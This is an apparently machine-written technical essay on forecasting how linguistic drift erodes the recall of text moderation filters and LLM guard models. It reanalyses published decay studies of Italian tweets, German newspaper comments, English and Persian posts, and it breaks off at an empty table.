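# Forecasting how fast language change erodes the recall of text safety filters

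## Text safety filters, changing language and the quantity to forecast

A text safety filter is a classifier that reads a text and decides whether to flag it as harmful. Newspapers use these filters on reader comments, social media companies on posts, and chatbot developers on users' messages and the model's replies. Each operator decides what counts as harmful, and its rules may cover harms as different as insults, fraud and the encouragement of suicide.

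A filter is trained on texts written before some date and then applied to texts written after it. Meanwhile, people coin words, give old words new senses and find new targets. Linguistic drift is the change over time in the words people use and what those words mean. Temporal decay is the loss of a fixed filter's performance as its training data age. Operators worry most about losing recall, the share of harmful texts that the filter flags, because a harmful text that it misses may reach readers before a moderator sees it. Researchers already have models of how a new word spreads through an online community. An operator who could use such a model to forecast recall would know when to retrain the filter before it had missed many harmful texts.

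### From word lists to language models

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words. *SoK* (2025), a survey of defences against attempts to get harmful answers out of chatbots, ranks keyword matching as the most elementary way to check a chatbot's output. A moderator can see at once why a list flagged a text. But a list catches only the words on it, and it also flags harmless uses of those words.

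Next came trained classifiers, models that learn from a large number of human-labelled texts to give any new text a score, usually between 0 and 1. The best-known example is Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw opened in 2017. According to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Publishers such as the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems, and AI researchers used it to remove toxic text from training data and to grade their models' output. OpenAI runs a comparable moderation service, which according to *RSafe* (2025) was trained on more than 150,000 labelled samples and sorts harm into 13 categories.

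Most current filters are large language models. *GSPR* (2025) describes these "guardrails" as auxiliary models that filter the unsafe inputs and outputs of another model. *Opir* (2026) describes Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard as general text-generating models that developers fine-tuned to write a structured verdict, typically under a prompt that states the policy. Filters also cover a wider range of harms than before. According to *Bielik Guard* (2026), Llama Guard 3 works with 14 hazard categories, and Granite Guardian also checks whether the documents a chatbot retrieved support its answer. Some operators instead prompt a general-purpose model to judge text, without fine-tuning it. In the support thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a reply on behalf of the forum software Discourse says that its customers now use a language-model triage feature in place of Perspective.

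Using a language model as the filter changes the drift problem but doesn't remove it. An operator can add a new term to the policy prompt in minutes, once somebody has noticed it. New categories of harm are harder to add. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that guard models with a fixed set of categories need retraining or relabelling to handle a new one. A fine-tuned guard also has two training dates, one for the general text it learned the language from and one for the safety labels, and these may be a year or more apart.

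### Counting right and wrong decisions

Suppose that a newspaper passes 10,000 comments through its filter and that moderators then read every one of them. The numbers here are invented.

| | Filter flags it | Filter lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful comments | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Harmless comments | 190 | 9,310 | 9,500 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Five quantities follow from the table:

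- Recall, the share of harmful texts that the filter flags: 400 / 500 = 80%.
- The false positive rate, the share of harmless texts that the filter flags: 190 / 9,500 = 2%.
- Precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful: 400 / 590 = 68%.
- Prevalence, the share of all texts that are harmful: 500 / 10,000 = 5%.
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.68 × 0.80 / (0.68 + 0.80) = 0.73.

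Recall uses only the top row of the table, and the false positive rate uses only the second. Precision and F1 use both rows, so they change with prevalence even when the filter's error rates do not. This makes it risky to infer recall from a published F1. *RSafe* reports that Llama Guard 3 reached an F1 of 0.939 with a false positive rate of 0.040 on Meta's internal English tests. Those figures fit a recall of 0.92 if half the test texts were harmful, and 0.97 if 30% were. Accuracy is an even worse guide to recall. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, has proposed it as one metric for testing detection technology, defining it as the share of all classifications that were correct. The filter in the table has an accuracy of 97%, but a filter that never flagged anything would have 95%.

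Most trained filters output a score, and the operator picks a decision threshold above which a text is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful texts but also flags more harmless ones. Any such filter can reach 100% recall by flagging everything, so a recall figure means little without the corresponding false positive rate. Hartmann and colleagues write that Perspective's scores did not correspond to any real-world quantity, and that researchers chose thresholds study by study, often without reporting them.

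Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, chose their thresholds more carefully. They tried every threshold from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.01, kept those that gave a recall of at least 0.85 on validation data resembling the training set, and then took the one with the best F1 averaged over the two classes. A filter trained on older comments from one source and tuned this way had a recall of 0.845 on later comments from that source. Another filter, trained on a different set of toxic comments and tuned the same way, had a recall of only 0.711 on DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers. The shortfall on DynaHate comes from a change of dataset, so it doesn't measure how fast recall decays, but it does show that a threshold tuned to reach a certain recall on one set of texts may not reach it on others.

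Xin and colleagues also distinguish recall from the share of all texts that are both harmful and missed. In the table above, the filter misses 20% of the harmful comments, and those misses make up 1% of all comments. In their results, one method of updating the filter left fewer misses among all comments than another (5.0% against 6.1%) but had lower recall (0.850 against 0.878). Both results can hold only if harmful comments made up about a third of the first method's evaluation set and half of the second's, although the paper describes the sets as the same.

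### What changes, and what it does to recall

For a fixed filter, recall at time $t$ is an average over the harmful texts of that time:

$$R_t = \sum_x p_t(x \mid \text{harmful})\, f(x)$$

Here $x$ is a text, $p_t(x \mid \text{harmful})$ is how common that text is among harmful ones, and $f(x)$ is 1 if the filter flags it and 0 otherwise. Since $f$ is fixed, recall can change only when the mix of harmful texts changes. This gives a way to classify the changes that can hurt a filter.

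A filter can miss harmful texts that depend on new words, because it has no examples of those words to learn from. Old words with new meanings can raise the false positive rate or lower recall. "Sick" has picked up an approving sense, so a filter that learned it as an insult will flag compliments. When a harmless word acquires a hateful sense, the filter can miss the hateful uses. Some coded terms also keep their innocent sense, so flagging every use would also catch innocent texts.

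New topics and targets are a separate matter, since abuse may use old vocabulary against people absent from the training data. In *No Time Like the Present*, Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022) studied 256,173 reader comments submitted to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020, of which its moderators rejected about 6.5%. They listed the most frequent words that first appeared in the last eight months. A few are insults ("nazisau" appears 24 times in one two-month window and 51 in the next), but the pandemic dominates the list, with words for lockdowns, masks and virologists. Most of the new vocabulary in this newspaper's comments came from the news, so a count of new words alone would be a poor guide to how much abuse a filter was about to miss.

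Recall stays the same when harmful texts become more or less common, as long as the mix of harmful texts doesn't change. Changing the rules does affect recall, because it changes which texts count as harmful. If management bans a type of insult in June that it tolerated in May, the filter's recall can drop immediately even if people write the same way as before.

Research on changing data calls the general problem concept drift and classifies these cases by which probability changes. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) uses $X$ for the input and $y$ for the correct label. A change in $p(X)$ is virtual drift, which an operator can detect without labels. A change in $p(y \mid X)$, the correct label for a given input, is real drift, and detecting it typically requires labelled data. Justen and colleagues apply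 this distinction to moderation. They class new language, new targets of abuse and changes in prevalence as virtual drift, and a new hate speech law or a stricter editor as causes of real drift. *Active learning for data streams* (2023) treats a change in prevalence separately, as label distribution shift. This is more useful for forecasting recall, because prevalence is the only one of these changes that does not itself affect recall.

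Virtual drift can harm a filter even though, as *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) notes, it leaves the decision boundary unchanged. That boundary is the correct one, which the filter only approximates. The approximation is good where the training texts were dense and close to guesswork where they were sparse, and new words push texts into the sparse regions. Words with new meanings have features of both kinds of drift. The rules stay the same, but to a filter that sees only the text, an identical sentence has gone from harmless to harmful, which is real drift. In practice, virtual and real drift often occur together.

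Drift also varies in pace. Cerqueira and colleagues call it abrupt when one distribution replaces another at a single point, gradual when the old and new distributions coexist for a while before the new one takes over, and incremental when a single distribution keeps evolving. The spread of a coded term looks most like gradual drift, because some people use the new term while others still write the old one. Justen and colleagues treat the pandemic as a case of abrupt drift.

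A diffusion curve plots the use of a word over time as it spreads. It is often S-shaped, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. In the German comments, uses of "corona" rose from 123 in January and February 2020 to 3,019 in the next two months, then fell to 2,426 in the two after that. Forecasters hope to use the early part of a coded term's curve to predict how many harmful texts will soon depend on that term.

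### The forecast

The quantity to forecast is $R(h, \alpha)$, the recall of an unchanged filter on harmful texts $h$ months after its training data end, with the false positive rate held fixed at $\alpha$. A complete forecast includes an uncertainty range, for example: "Twelve months after the training data end, at a false positive rate of 2%, recall will be 0.72, with an 80% chance that it lies between 0.66 and 0.77."

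The scores of harmless texts drift too, so we assume here that the operator leaves the model unchanged but resets the threshold each month to keep the false positive rate at $\alpha$. If the operator never changes the threshold, recall will be somewhat different and the false positive rate will vary over time. A keyword list has no threshold, so one can only forecast its recall and false positive rate as a pair.

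A filter counts as "left unchanged" only if nobody retrains it, edits its policy prompt or adds to its word list. Commercial services often break this condition, sometimes without announcing it. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without version numbers or change logs, though Hartmann and colleagues consider the update warranted given how slurs and coded language had evolved. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored a standard set of prompts for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), around 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. Differences between a service's scores in two different years are therefore poor evidence of decay unless the model is known to have stayed the same.

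The forecast also needs a fixed population and a fixed set of rules. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, argue that a figure on moderation quality holds only for the setting it describes, such as one version of the model enforcing one policy in one language and one country over a stated period. The same restriction suits a forecast of recall. Labels at month $h$ should follow the rules in force when training ended, since a model of how words spread cannot predict a management decision to change those rules.

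The uncertainty range has to allow for measurement error as well as uncertainty about the future. If true recall is 0.80 and moderators check it on 500 harmful texts, chance alone can move the result by about 3.5 percentage points either way (a 95% interval). If 5% of texts are harmful, moderators would have to label about 10,000 randomly sampled texts to find those 500.

Published results rarely come in this form. Justen and colleagues do report monthly figures for a filter trained on data from before November 2019. By June 2020 its F1 had fallen from 0.655 to 0.473, while its recall had fallen only from 0.661 to 0.605. These figures are probably averages over accepted and rejected comments, so the recall is not for abusive comments alone. The F1 of a single class must lie between its precision and its recall, and the reported F1 is lower than both.

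The forecast is most directly useful to people who run a filter and must decide when to retrain it and how many new labels to pay for. Justen and colleagues argue that in a newsroom where moderators review whatever the filter flags, high recall is worth many false alarms. The acceptable false positive rate then depends on how much the moderators can read, and the filter's operators need to forecast how long recall will hold at that rate.

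Buyers also need this forecast, because the filter with the best recall today may lose it fastest. Many are choosing a filter now because Perspective will shut down on December 31, 2026, with no direct help for users moving to another service, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

Since July 2025, rules adopted by the European Commission have required platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation using common templates. The largest platforms must report twice a year. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined eight large platforms' first reports in the new format, which cover the second half of 2025. Agarwal and colleagues observe that the underlying law, the Digital Services Act, never defines accuracy. Even if a platform chose to report recall, it would give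 only one figure for six months of changing language.

In Britain, Ofcom's 2025 draft asked certain services to configure detection technology for an "appropriate balance between precision and recall", taking into account prevalence and false positives. It gave no figures, and the lawyer Graham Smith objected in *Ofcom’s Proactive Technology Measures* (2025), an article for the Society for Computers and Law, that two similar services could reach opposite conclusions about what was acceptable. Ofcom has since postponed part of the question, promising in a November 16, 2026 update to its *Statement* (2025) to consult next spring on technology to detect a broader range of harms. A service that sets such a balance when it installs a filter will need some idea of how long the balance will last.

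## Measuring past decay without being misled by the metric

To forecast how fast recall will fall, an operator needs to know how fast it has fallen in the past. The operator can measure this by training a filter on old texts and testing it on newer ones. But most published tests report F1, which can fall by more than half while recall rises. This happened in a 2020 study of Italian tweets that later papers often cite as evidence of rapid decay. Justen and colleagues' study of German newspaper comments gives better evidence of decay, but its published figures are not enough to determine how recall on abusive comments changed.

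### Time-ordered tests

Researchers usually test a classifier by shuffling their labelled texts and holding some of them back. Shuffling puts texts from every month into both sets, so the filter learns March's vocabulary before it judges March's texts. A filter in real use never has that advantage. In a time-ordered test, every training text is older than every test text. To measure the decay of recall, an operator can run one like this:

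1. Choose a cut-off date and train the filter only on texts from before it. The texts for tuning the model should also come from before that date.
2. Leave the filter unchanged. For each later month, label a sample of that month's texts under the rules in force at the cut-off.
3. For each month, set the threshold so that the filter flags a fixed share of the harmless texts, say 2%, and record its recall on the harmful ones.
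4. Train a control filter of the same type on the same number of texts from the months just before the test month. Run it on the same sample at the same false positive rate.
5. Repeat from other cut-off dates, in case the first was unusual.

Research on malicious software has set out several of these rules. In *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) studied 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% malicious. A well-known detector called Drebin had an F1 of 0.85 when they shuffled the apps. When they trained it on 2014 and tested it on each month of the next four years, its F1 averaged 0.50. Shuffling raises the score because malicious apps come in families, and a detector that has seen one member can recognise the rest. Abusive texts about the same news event probably raise a text filter's score in a similar way.

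Kan and colleagues also require the two classes to come from the same period. If the harmful texts date from 2018 and the harmless ones from 2020, a classifier can score well by recognising the year. It's easy to break this rule by accident. In *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023) sorted abusive and harmless texts by date separately to keep the share of abusive texts equal in their training and test sets. This can leave the two classes covering different dates.

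Another of their rules is that the test set should contain a realistic share of malicious apps. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, argue instead that it should contain enough examples of each class to measure recall and the false positive rate precisely, and that one can then calculate precision for any prevalence. Brabec and colleagues are right when the goal is to measure recall at a fixed false positive rate, since neither quantity depends on prevalence. A realistic share matters when researchers report raw precision or F1.

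The control filter is there because a fixed filter's results can fall for reasons other than age. One month's abuse may simply be harder to recognise than another's, in which case a new filter would do badly too. But the control can't replace the monthly series, because a new filter can beat an old one whose recall hasn't fallen. Agarwal and Nenkova (2021), in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, distinguish between a fixed model getting worse and a newer model being better. In their experiments on four English tasks, none of them abuse detection, retraining on newer data always helped, but models built on pre-trained language models didn't always get worse without retraining.

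Agarwal and Nenkova kept their training sets equal in size, because adding training data usually improves a model, which would exaggerate the benefit of retraining. They also warn against relying on a single test year. Twitter raised its character limit in late 2017, so tweets from 2018 are longer and contain more names than earlier ones, which could make newer training data look more valuable than it usually is.

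Researchers often condense the results into one number. Kan and colleagues use the average over all test months, which they call the area under time. Over 48 months it was 0.50 for Drebin and 0.49 for a neural network trained on the same features, but the neural network was ahead in the second year (0.55 against 0.51) and behind in the third (0.35 against 0.39). *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021) instead fits a straight line to the scores of models trained in different years and tested on the same year, and reports the slope. That slope measures how much newer training data would help. A forecast of recall needs the monthly figures for a fixed filter, because the operator wants to know when recall will drop too low.

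### Correcting F1 for prevalence

Many studies publish only precision, recall and F1. If they also give the share of harmful texts in each test set, one can recover the false positive rate. Let $R$ be recall, $P$ precision and $\pi$ prevalence. The filter correctly flags a share $\pi R$ of all texts and wrongly flags a share $(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}$, so

$$P = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}} \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \text{FPR} = R \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \cdot \frac{1-P}{P}.$$

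With both error rates known, one can calculate the F1 that the same filter would have at any other prevalence $\pi_0$:

$$F_1(\pi_0) = \frac{2\pi_0 R}{\pi_0 R + \pi_0 + (1-\pi_0)\,\text{FPR}}.$$

The invented newspaper filter from the previous section has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%. When 5% of comments are harmful, its F1 is 0.73. If that share falls to 1%, its F1 falls to 0.42, although it makes the same decisions on the same kinds of text. Precision drops because there are fewer harmful comments to catch and slightly more harmless ones to flag by mistake.

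Prevalence can even change which filter looks better, as Brabec and colleagues point out. Suppose a second, more cautious filter has a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. At a prevalence of 5%, its F1 is 0.71, slightly below the first filter's 0.73. At 1%, its F1 is 0.57, well above the first filter's.

Siblini and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, recommend calculating F1 at one fixed reference prevalence when comparing a model's performance in different periods. In their example, a fraud detector's score fell over time, but so did the share of fraudulent transactions, so they could not tell from the score alone whether the detector had got worse. An appendix to *Steering LLMs?* (2026) derives the same adjustment.

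Some studies report macro averages, which give the harmful and harmless classes equal weight. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) shows that macro precision and macro F1 still depend on prevalence. Macro recall does not depend on prevalence and, with two classes, equals $(R + 1 - \text{FPR})/2$, the average of the share of harmful texts that the filter flags and the share of harmless texts that it lets through.

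### Italian tweets, 2018–2019

*Time of Your Hate* (Florio, Basile and colleagues, 2020) examines how long a classifier for hate speech against immigrants, Muslims and Roma stays reliable after training. It uses data from Contro l'odio, a service that had monitored Italian Twitter since 2018 with a classifier trained on tweets from 2017.

Their fixed training set had 11,009 tweets from 2015 to 2017. They tested on a random sample of about 2,000 tweets from each month between September 2018 and February 2019. Three people labelled each test tweet. They compared AlBERTo, a version of the language model BERT pre-trained on Italian tweets, with a support vector machine (SVM), an older type of classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. They trained each model five times and averaged the results.

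AlBERTo's F1 on hateful tweets fell by 0.227, from 0.557 in September to 0.330 in February, and the SVM's fell by 0.284. Later authors treated these losses as proof of rapid decay. Justen and colleagues wrote that such a drop "would severely cripple the usability of these models". In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) cited the study as showing "sharp performance degradation", with falls in macro F1 of more than 10–15%.

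But AlBERTo's recall rose from 0.535 to 0.707 over the same six months, while hateful tweets fell from 32.5% to 8.6% of the test sample. The last two columns of this table are recalculated from the published figures using the formulas above.

| Test month | Hateful share | Precision | Recall | Published F1 | False positive rate | F1 if 32.5% were hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | 32.5% | 0.600 | 0.535 | 0.557 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
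| October 2018 | 17.1% | 0.399 | 0.691 | 0.503 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| November 2018 | 15.8% | 0.348 | 0.641 | 0.448 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| December 2018 | 15.9% | 0.331 | 0.703 | 0.445 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| January 2019 | 9.8% | 0.258 | 0.629 | 0.360 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| February 2019 | 8.6% | 0.218 | 0.707 | 0.330 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

At a constant prevalence, February's F1 would have been about 0.64, higher than September's. (The recalculated September figure differs slightly from the published one because the published figures are averages over five runs.) The SVM follows the same pattern. Its published F1 fell from 0.540 to 0.256, but its recall rose from 0.602 to 0.686 and its false positive rate rose from about 0.30 to 0.35. At September's prevalence, its February F1 would have been about 0.57, compared with 0.54 in September.

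If AlBERTo had kept September's error rates, the fall in prevalence alone would have cut its precision to 0.23 and its F1 to 0.32 by February. The published figures are 0.218 and 0.330, so the drop in prevalence can account for the whole decline.

Florio and colleagues noticed part of this. They reported that recall tended to rise, and suggested that the lower share of hateful tweets had probably hurt every classifier's results in the last two months. Papers that cite them usually leave this out.

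The recalculation doesn't prove that AlBERTo held up well, though. The model caught more hateful tweets in February but also flagged more harmless ones, and the published figures don't include its recall at a fixed false positive rate.

The labels are another problem. Florio and colleagues suspected that the annotators had become inconsistent because the examples in their guidelines came from earlier years. The filter's behaviour fits that suspicion. AlBERTo flagged about 29% of all tweets in September and 28% in February, while the share that annotators called hateful fell by almost three quarters. If hate had really become so much rarer and the filter's error rates had stayed the same, it would have flagged only about 20% in February. If annotators had instead stopped labelling the less obvious cases as hateful, the remaining hateful tweets would be easier to catch, which would raise recall.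 Any relabelled tweets that the filter flagged would count as false positives, which would raise the false positive rate. Both rates did rise, so a change in labelling may explain much of the pattern.

Comparing the filter with newer models on the same month's tweets gives better evidence that it was out of date, because the labels and prevalence are then the same for both. Florio and colleagues retrained AlBERTo for each test month on all the monthly samples before it. In October, when the retrained model had been retrained on only September's 1,991 tweets, its macro F1 was 0.679, against 0.674 for the fixed model. The gap grew to 0.052 in November, 0.076 in December, 0.077 in January and 0.092 in February, when the retrained model scored 0.679 and the fixed one 0.587.

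The retrained model's training set grew every month, so some of the widening gap comes from extra data. But by February it had 9,991 tweets, slightly fewer than the fixed model's 11,009 older ones. A version trained only on January's 2,000 tweets scored 0.673 in February, also far ahead of the fixed model. In this study, recent data were clearly more useful than old data.

But Twitter's interface had also cut the older tweets off at 140 characters, while the newer samples contained full messages, so tweets averaged 24 words in the fixed training set and 38 in the test sets. Some of the retrained models' advantage may come from training on tweets that looked like the test tweets, and some from labels that matched the annotators' current habits.

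The retrained model also had lower recall. In February it caught 53.9% of hateful tweets, against 70.7% for the fixed model. An operator who looked only at recall would have kept the fixed model. But the retrained model's false positive rate was about 9%, against 24% for the fixed model, so the two had very different thresholds.

If each model's scores for hateful and harmless tweets follow two bell curves of equal width, raising the fixed model's threshold until it flagged only 9% of harmless tweets would cut its recall to about 0.47, seven percentage points below the retrained model's 0.54. The true gap could be much smaller or larger, because this rough estimate depends on that assumption and on a February sample with only about 170 hateful tweets. With the models' raw scores, one could match the thresholds and measure the gap.

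Florio and colleagues also ranked the words in each month's tweets by how much more common they were than in the fixed training set. In January 2019, "sea" came first, because the Italian government had refused to let the rescue ship Sea-Watch into its ports. The United Nations migration pact was prominent in November and December. The words most typical of hateful tweets changed too. Verbs about drug dealing were common in November, and verbs about rape peaked in December. These are ordinary words that became common because of events in the news, so the study offers little evidence about coded terms.

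### German newspaper comments, 2018–2020

Justen and colleagues designed their test more carefully. They trained one filter on comments from before November 2019 and tested it on comments from the following eight months. As a control, they trained a second filter on the same number of comments, drawn at random from between November 2018 and June 2020. No test comment appeared in either training set. This design compares a random split with a time-ordered one on the same test comments.

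The researchers represented each comment by the frequencies of the 3,000 most common words and word pairs. A program called Auto-sklearn then tried 15 types of classifier and combined the best. Moderators had rejected only a small share of the comments, so the researchers discarded accepted comments at random until the dataset as a whole had equal numbers of accepted and rejected comments.

The overall F1 was 0.632 for the randomly trained filter and 0.590 for the time-ordered one. A newspaper that relied on the random split would therefore have expected slightly better results than it was going to get. The monthly results differ more:

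| Test month | Recall, time-ordered | Recall, random | F1, time-ordered | F1, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.661 | 0.693 | 0.655 | 0.693 |
| December 2019 | 0.653 | 0.694 | 0.621 | 0.672 |
| January 2020 | 0.655 | 0.659 | 0.641 | 0.651 |
| February 2020 | 0.622 | 0.651 | 0.593 | 0.636 |
| March 2020 | 0.603 | 0.677 | 0.525 | 0.642 |
| April 2020 | 0.603 | 0.648 | 0.532 | 0.617 |
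| May 2020 | 0.613 | 0.665 | 0.537 | 0.624 |
| June 2020 | 0.605 | 0.666 | 0.473 | 0.572 |

As the previous section noted, some of these F1 values are too low to describe a single class. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) describes two ways researchers average F1 over classes. One calculates F1 for each class and averages the results. The other averages precision and recall first, then calculates F1 from those averages. The first method never gives a higher result than the second, and the two can differ by as much as 0.5. In June 2020 the time-ordered filter's precision was 0.604 and its recall 0.605, so the second method would give about 0.60. The published 0.473 must come from the first. The recall columns are therefore also averages over the two classes, not recall on abusive comments.

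If these recall figures are simple averages, they don't depend on prevalence, and they show real decay. Between November and June, the time-ordered filter's average recall fell by 0.056, while the control's fell by only 0.027 and was slightly higher in June than in January. The control was trained on some comments from the later period and handled them about as well as before, so those comments can't have been much harder in themselves. Between January and March, the gap between the two filters grew from 0.004 to 0.074.

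However, the fall in F1 exaggerates the decay. The researchers balanced the classes over the whole dataset but apparently not within each month. Each month's class mix can be estimated from the three published averages, because only certain combinations of prevalence, recall and false positive rate produce them. In June, one class must have made up about 27% of the test comments. The same mix reproduces the control's June figures, which supports the estimate. In November, the split was about 45% to 55%. With November's mix, the time-ordered filter's June F1 would have been about 0.58 instead of 0.473. By this recalculation, roughly three fifths of the filter's published loss in F1 came from the change in class mix.

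The averages don't reveal which class was which, because swapping the two gives the same numbers. There are two possibilities for the time-ordered filter:

- Abusive comments grew from 45% to 73% of the test sample. In that case, recall on abusive comments fell from about 0.45 to 0.32, while the false positive rate stayed near 12%.
- Abusive comments shrank from 55% to 27% of the sample. In that case, recall hardly changed, at about 0.87 and then 0.89, while the false positive rate rose from about 55% to 68%.

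A newspaper would notice the first kind of decay as abuse getting through and the second as many false alarms. Under the second reading, the out-of-date filter had higher recall in June than the control (0.89 against 0.85) because it flagged more comments of both classes. The study therefore shows that the filter got worse at telling the two classes apart, but its table doesn't show how much recall on abusive comments fell.

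The timing does fit the pandemic, since the time-ordered filter's F1 fell from 0.641 in January to 0.525 in March. Justen and colleagues blame new vocabulary, and the pandemic words in their list support that explanation. In March and April 2020 these include "coronavirus" (611 uses), "maskenpflicht", the duty to wear a mask (229), and "hamsterkauf", panic buying (149).

But most of the new words came from the news, and they could make a comment harder to classify without being the reason it was abusive. The results therefore provide little evidence about the new-term share, which is the share of harmful texts that a filter can recognise only by understanding a term it did not learn in training. A forecast based on the spread of words needs that share, and neither study measured it.

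The control filter also doesn't show exactly what retraining would have achieved. Only 32.7% of its training comments came from the test period, so it was mostly trained on old comments. Justen and colleagues think this may be why its F1 also declined, although the change in class mix probably contributed. A filter retrained on more recent data could have done better. But some of the control's training comments were newer than the ones it was classifying, which is an advantage no real filter would have. A filter retrained in February, for example, would have no examples of words that first appeared in March.

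In another experiment, Justen and colleagues divided the data into five four-month blocks, cut each to 5,007 comments, trained a filter on each block and tested it on all the others. F1 fell by up to 0.31 when the test block was newer than the training block, but fell little or not at all when it was older. They suggest that the difference arises because later comments still mention earlier people and events, so a filter trained on them also learns much of the older vocabulary.

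That explanation is plausible, but the last block, from March to June 2020, may account for part of the difference. In tests between blocks, it appears only as test data in the forward direction and only as training data in the backward direction. It also had the pandemic vocabulary and, judging by the June figures, an uneven class mix. That mix would lower F1 in forward tests even if the filters' error rates had stayed the same. Operators always use a filter forwards in time, so an average over both directions would make decay look slower than it is for them.

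## What multi-year and large-model studies show about the rate of decay

The Italian and German tests each followed a filter for less than a year. Studies of longer periods report anything from a gain in recall to a loss of 44 percentage points, but much of that range has little to do with a filter's age. Thresholds and prevalence changed, and an Australian cooking show accounts for most of the abuse in the later part of a widely used English dataset. Where the published figures allow a correction for such factors, the losses range from zero to about 20 points. None of these studies gives a monthly series of recall at a fixed false positive rate, so an operator can't take a decay rate directly from any of them.

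### Fine-tuned filters on posts from another period

Jin and colleagues compared random and time-ordered splits of five collections of posts in English, Chinese, Spanish and Italian. They trained on 70% of each collection, tuned on 15% and tested on the remaining 15%, which were the latest posts in the time-ordered split. For English they fine-tuned a version of the language model RoBERTa already trained on 11 hate speech datasets, and for the other languages they fine-tuned BERT models. Both splits had the same share of abusive posts, so prevalence can't explain differences in their results.

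Unusually, they also published recall on abusive posts alone. But the splits had different false positive rates, which I calculated from their figures for non-abusive posts. The last column below therefore estimates the time-ordered filter's recall if its threshold were reset to match the random split's false positive rate. This estimate is rough because it relies on the same bell-curve assumption as the one for the Italian tweets in the previous section.

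| Posts | Period covered | Recall, random | Recall, time-ordered | False positive rate, random | False positive rate, time-ordered | Estimated recall at equal false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, sexism and racism | 33 months | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| English, general abuse | 10 days | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Chinese, sexism | 8 years | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
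| Spanish, hate speech | 10 months | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Italian, hate speech | 26 months | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

On the first English dataset, about half of the 44-point loss occurs because the filter flags less text of every kind. An operator could have cut the loss to about 22 points by resetting the threshold, but would otherwise have lost all 44. With the threshold reset, the Spanish loss becomes a gain and the Chinese gain disappears, while the Italian loss and the smaller loss on the second English dataset don't shrink. But the published accuracy figures imply that the Italian test set held only about 80 abusive tweets, so chance alone could account for much of the Italian loss.

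The drop on the first English dataset comes from tweets about one television show. The people who built the dataset in 2016 had searched Twitter for several terms, including the hashtag of *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking contest. In 2015 viewers turned on two contestants, Kat and Andre. The time-ordered test set starts in March of that year, and most of its abusive tweets are about the show. The filter tended to miss tweets that insulted a contestant by name, and did better when the tweet also contained a word like "girls" or "blondes". Jin and colleagues suggest that a model can't connect the names with women or with abuse if they weren't in its training data. When they deleted topic-related words from the whole dataset, the gap in macro F1 between the two splits shrank from 12.9 to 9.7 points, but only because the result on the random split got much worse while the time-ordered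 result got slightly worse.

The later tweets weren't inherently harder to classify. OpenAssistant, a general-purpose 30-billion-parameter model that Jin and colleagues prompted without fine-tuning, scored higher on them (macro F1 of 0.71) than on the random test set (0.64). The later tweets contained more swearing, which probably helped the model classify them.

Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*, tested ten model variants on five Twitter tasks. For each task, they compared training on older tweets only with training on an equally large mixture that included tweets from the test period. Models trained only on older tweets lost 4.5 points of accuracy on hate speech, 2.4 points (F1) on finding names in tweets, 1.7 on deciding what a name refers to, and 0.8 on sorting tweets by topic. They lost nothing on sentiment.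 Ushio and Camacho-Collados consider the losses on hate speech and the two name tasks consistent across models, and the results for topic and sentiment not significant.

Their hate speech data come from the same 2016 collection. The training tweets run up to March 3, 2015, and the test tweets cover the next eleven days. The class mix also differed between the two training sets. After Ushio and Camacho-Collados equalised it, the average relative gain in accuracy from recent tweets fell from 5.2% to 3.1%, and for two of the ten models it vanished. They print two examples of hate speech tweets that the older filters always got wrong and the newer ones always got right, and both are about *My Kitchen Rules*. The two studies therefore can't count as independent evidence that English hate speech filters decay quickly. Both are also dated, since the filters they fine-tuned are small by current standards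 and the English tweets are about ten years old.

The longest series covers ten years of Persian tweets. In *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) labelled 1,000 tweets from each year between 2013 and 2022. They then tested a version of the language model Llama 3 on every year. It had been fine-tuned on a separate set of tweets from 2020 to early 2023, so the test runs backwards in time. As a control, they fine-tuned Llama 3 on a sample from all ten years. They also prompted GPT-5 without labelled examples. The table shows averages of their yearly recall figures, with differences calculated before rounding.

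| Test years | Trained on 2020–2023 | Trained on all years | Difference | GPT-5, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
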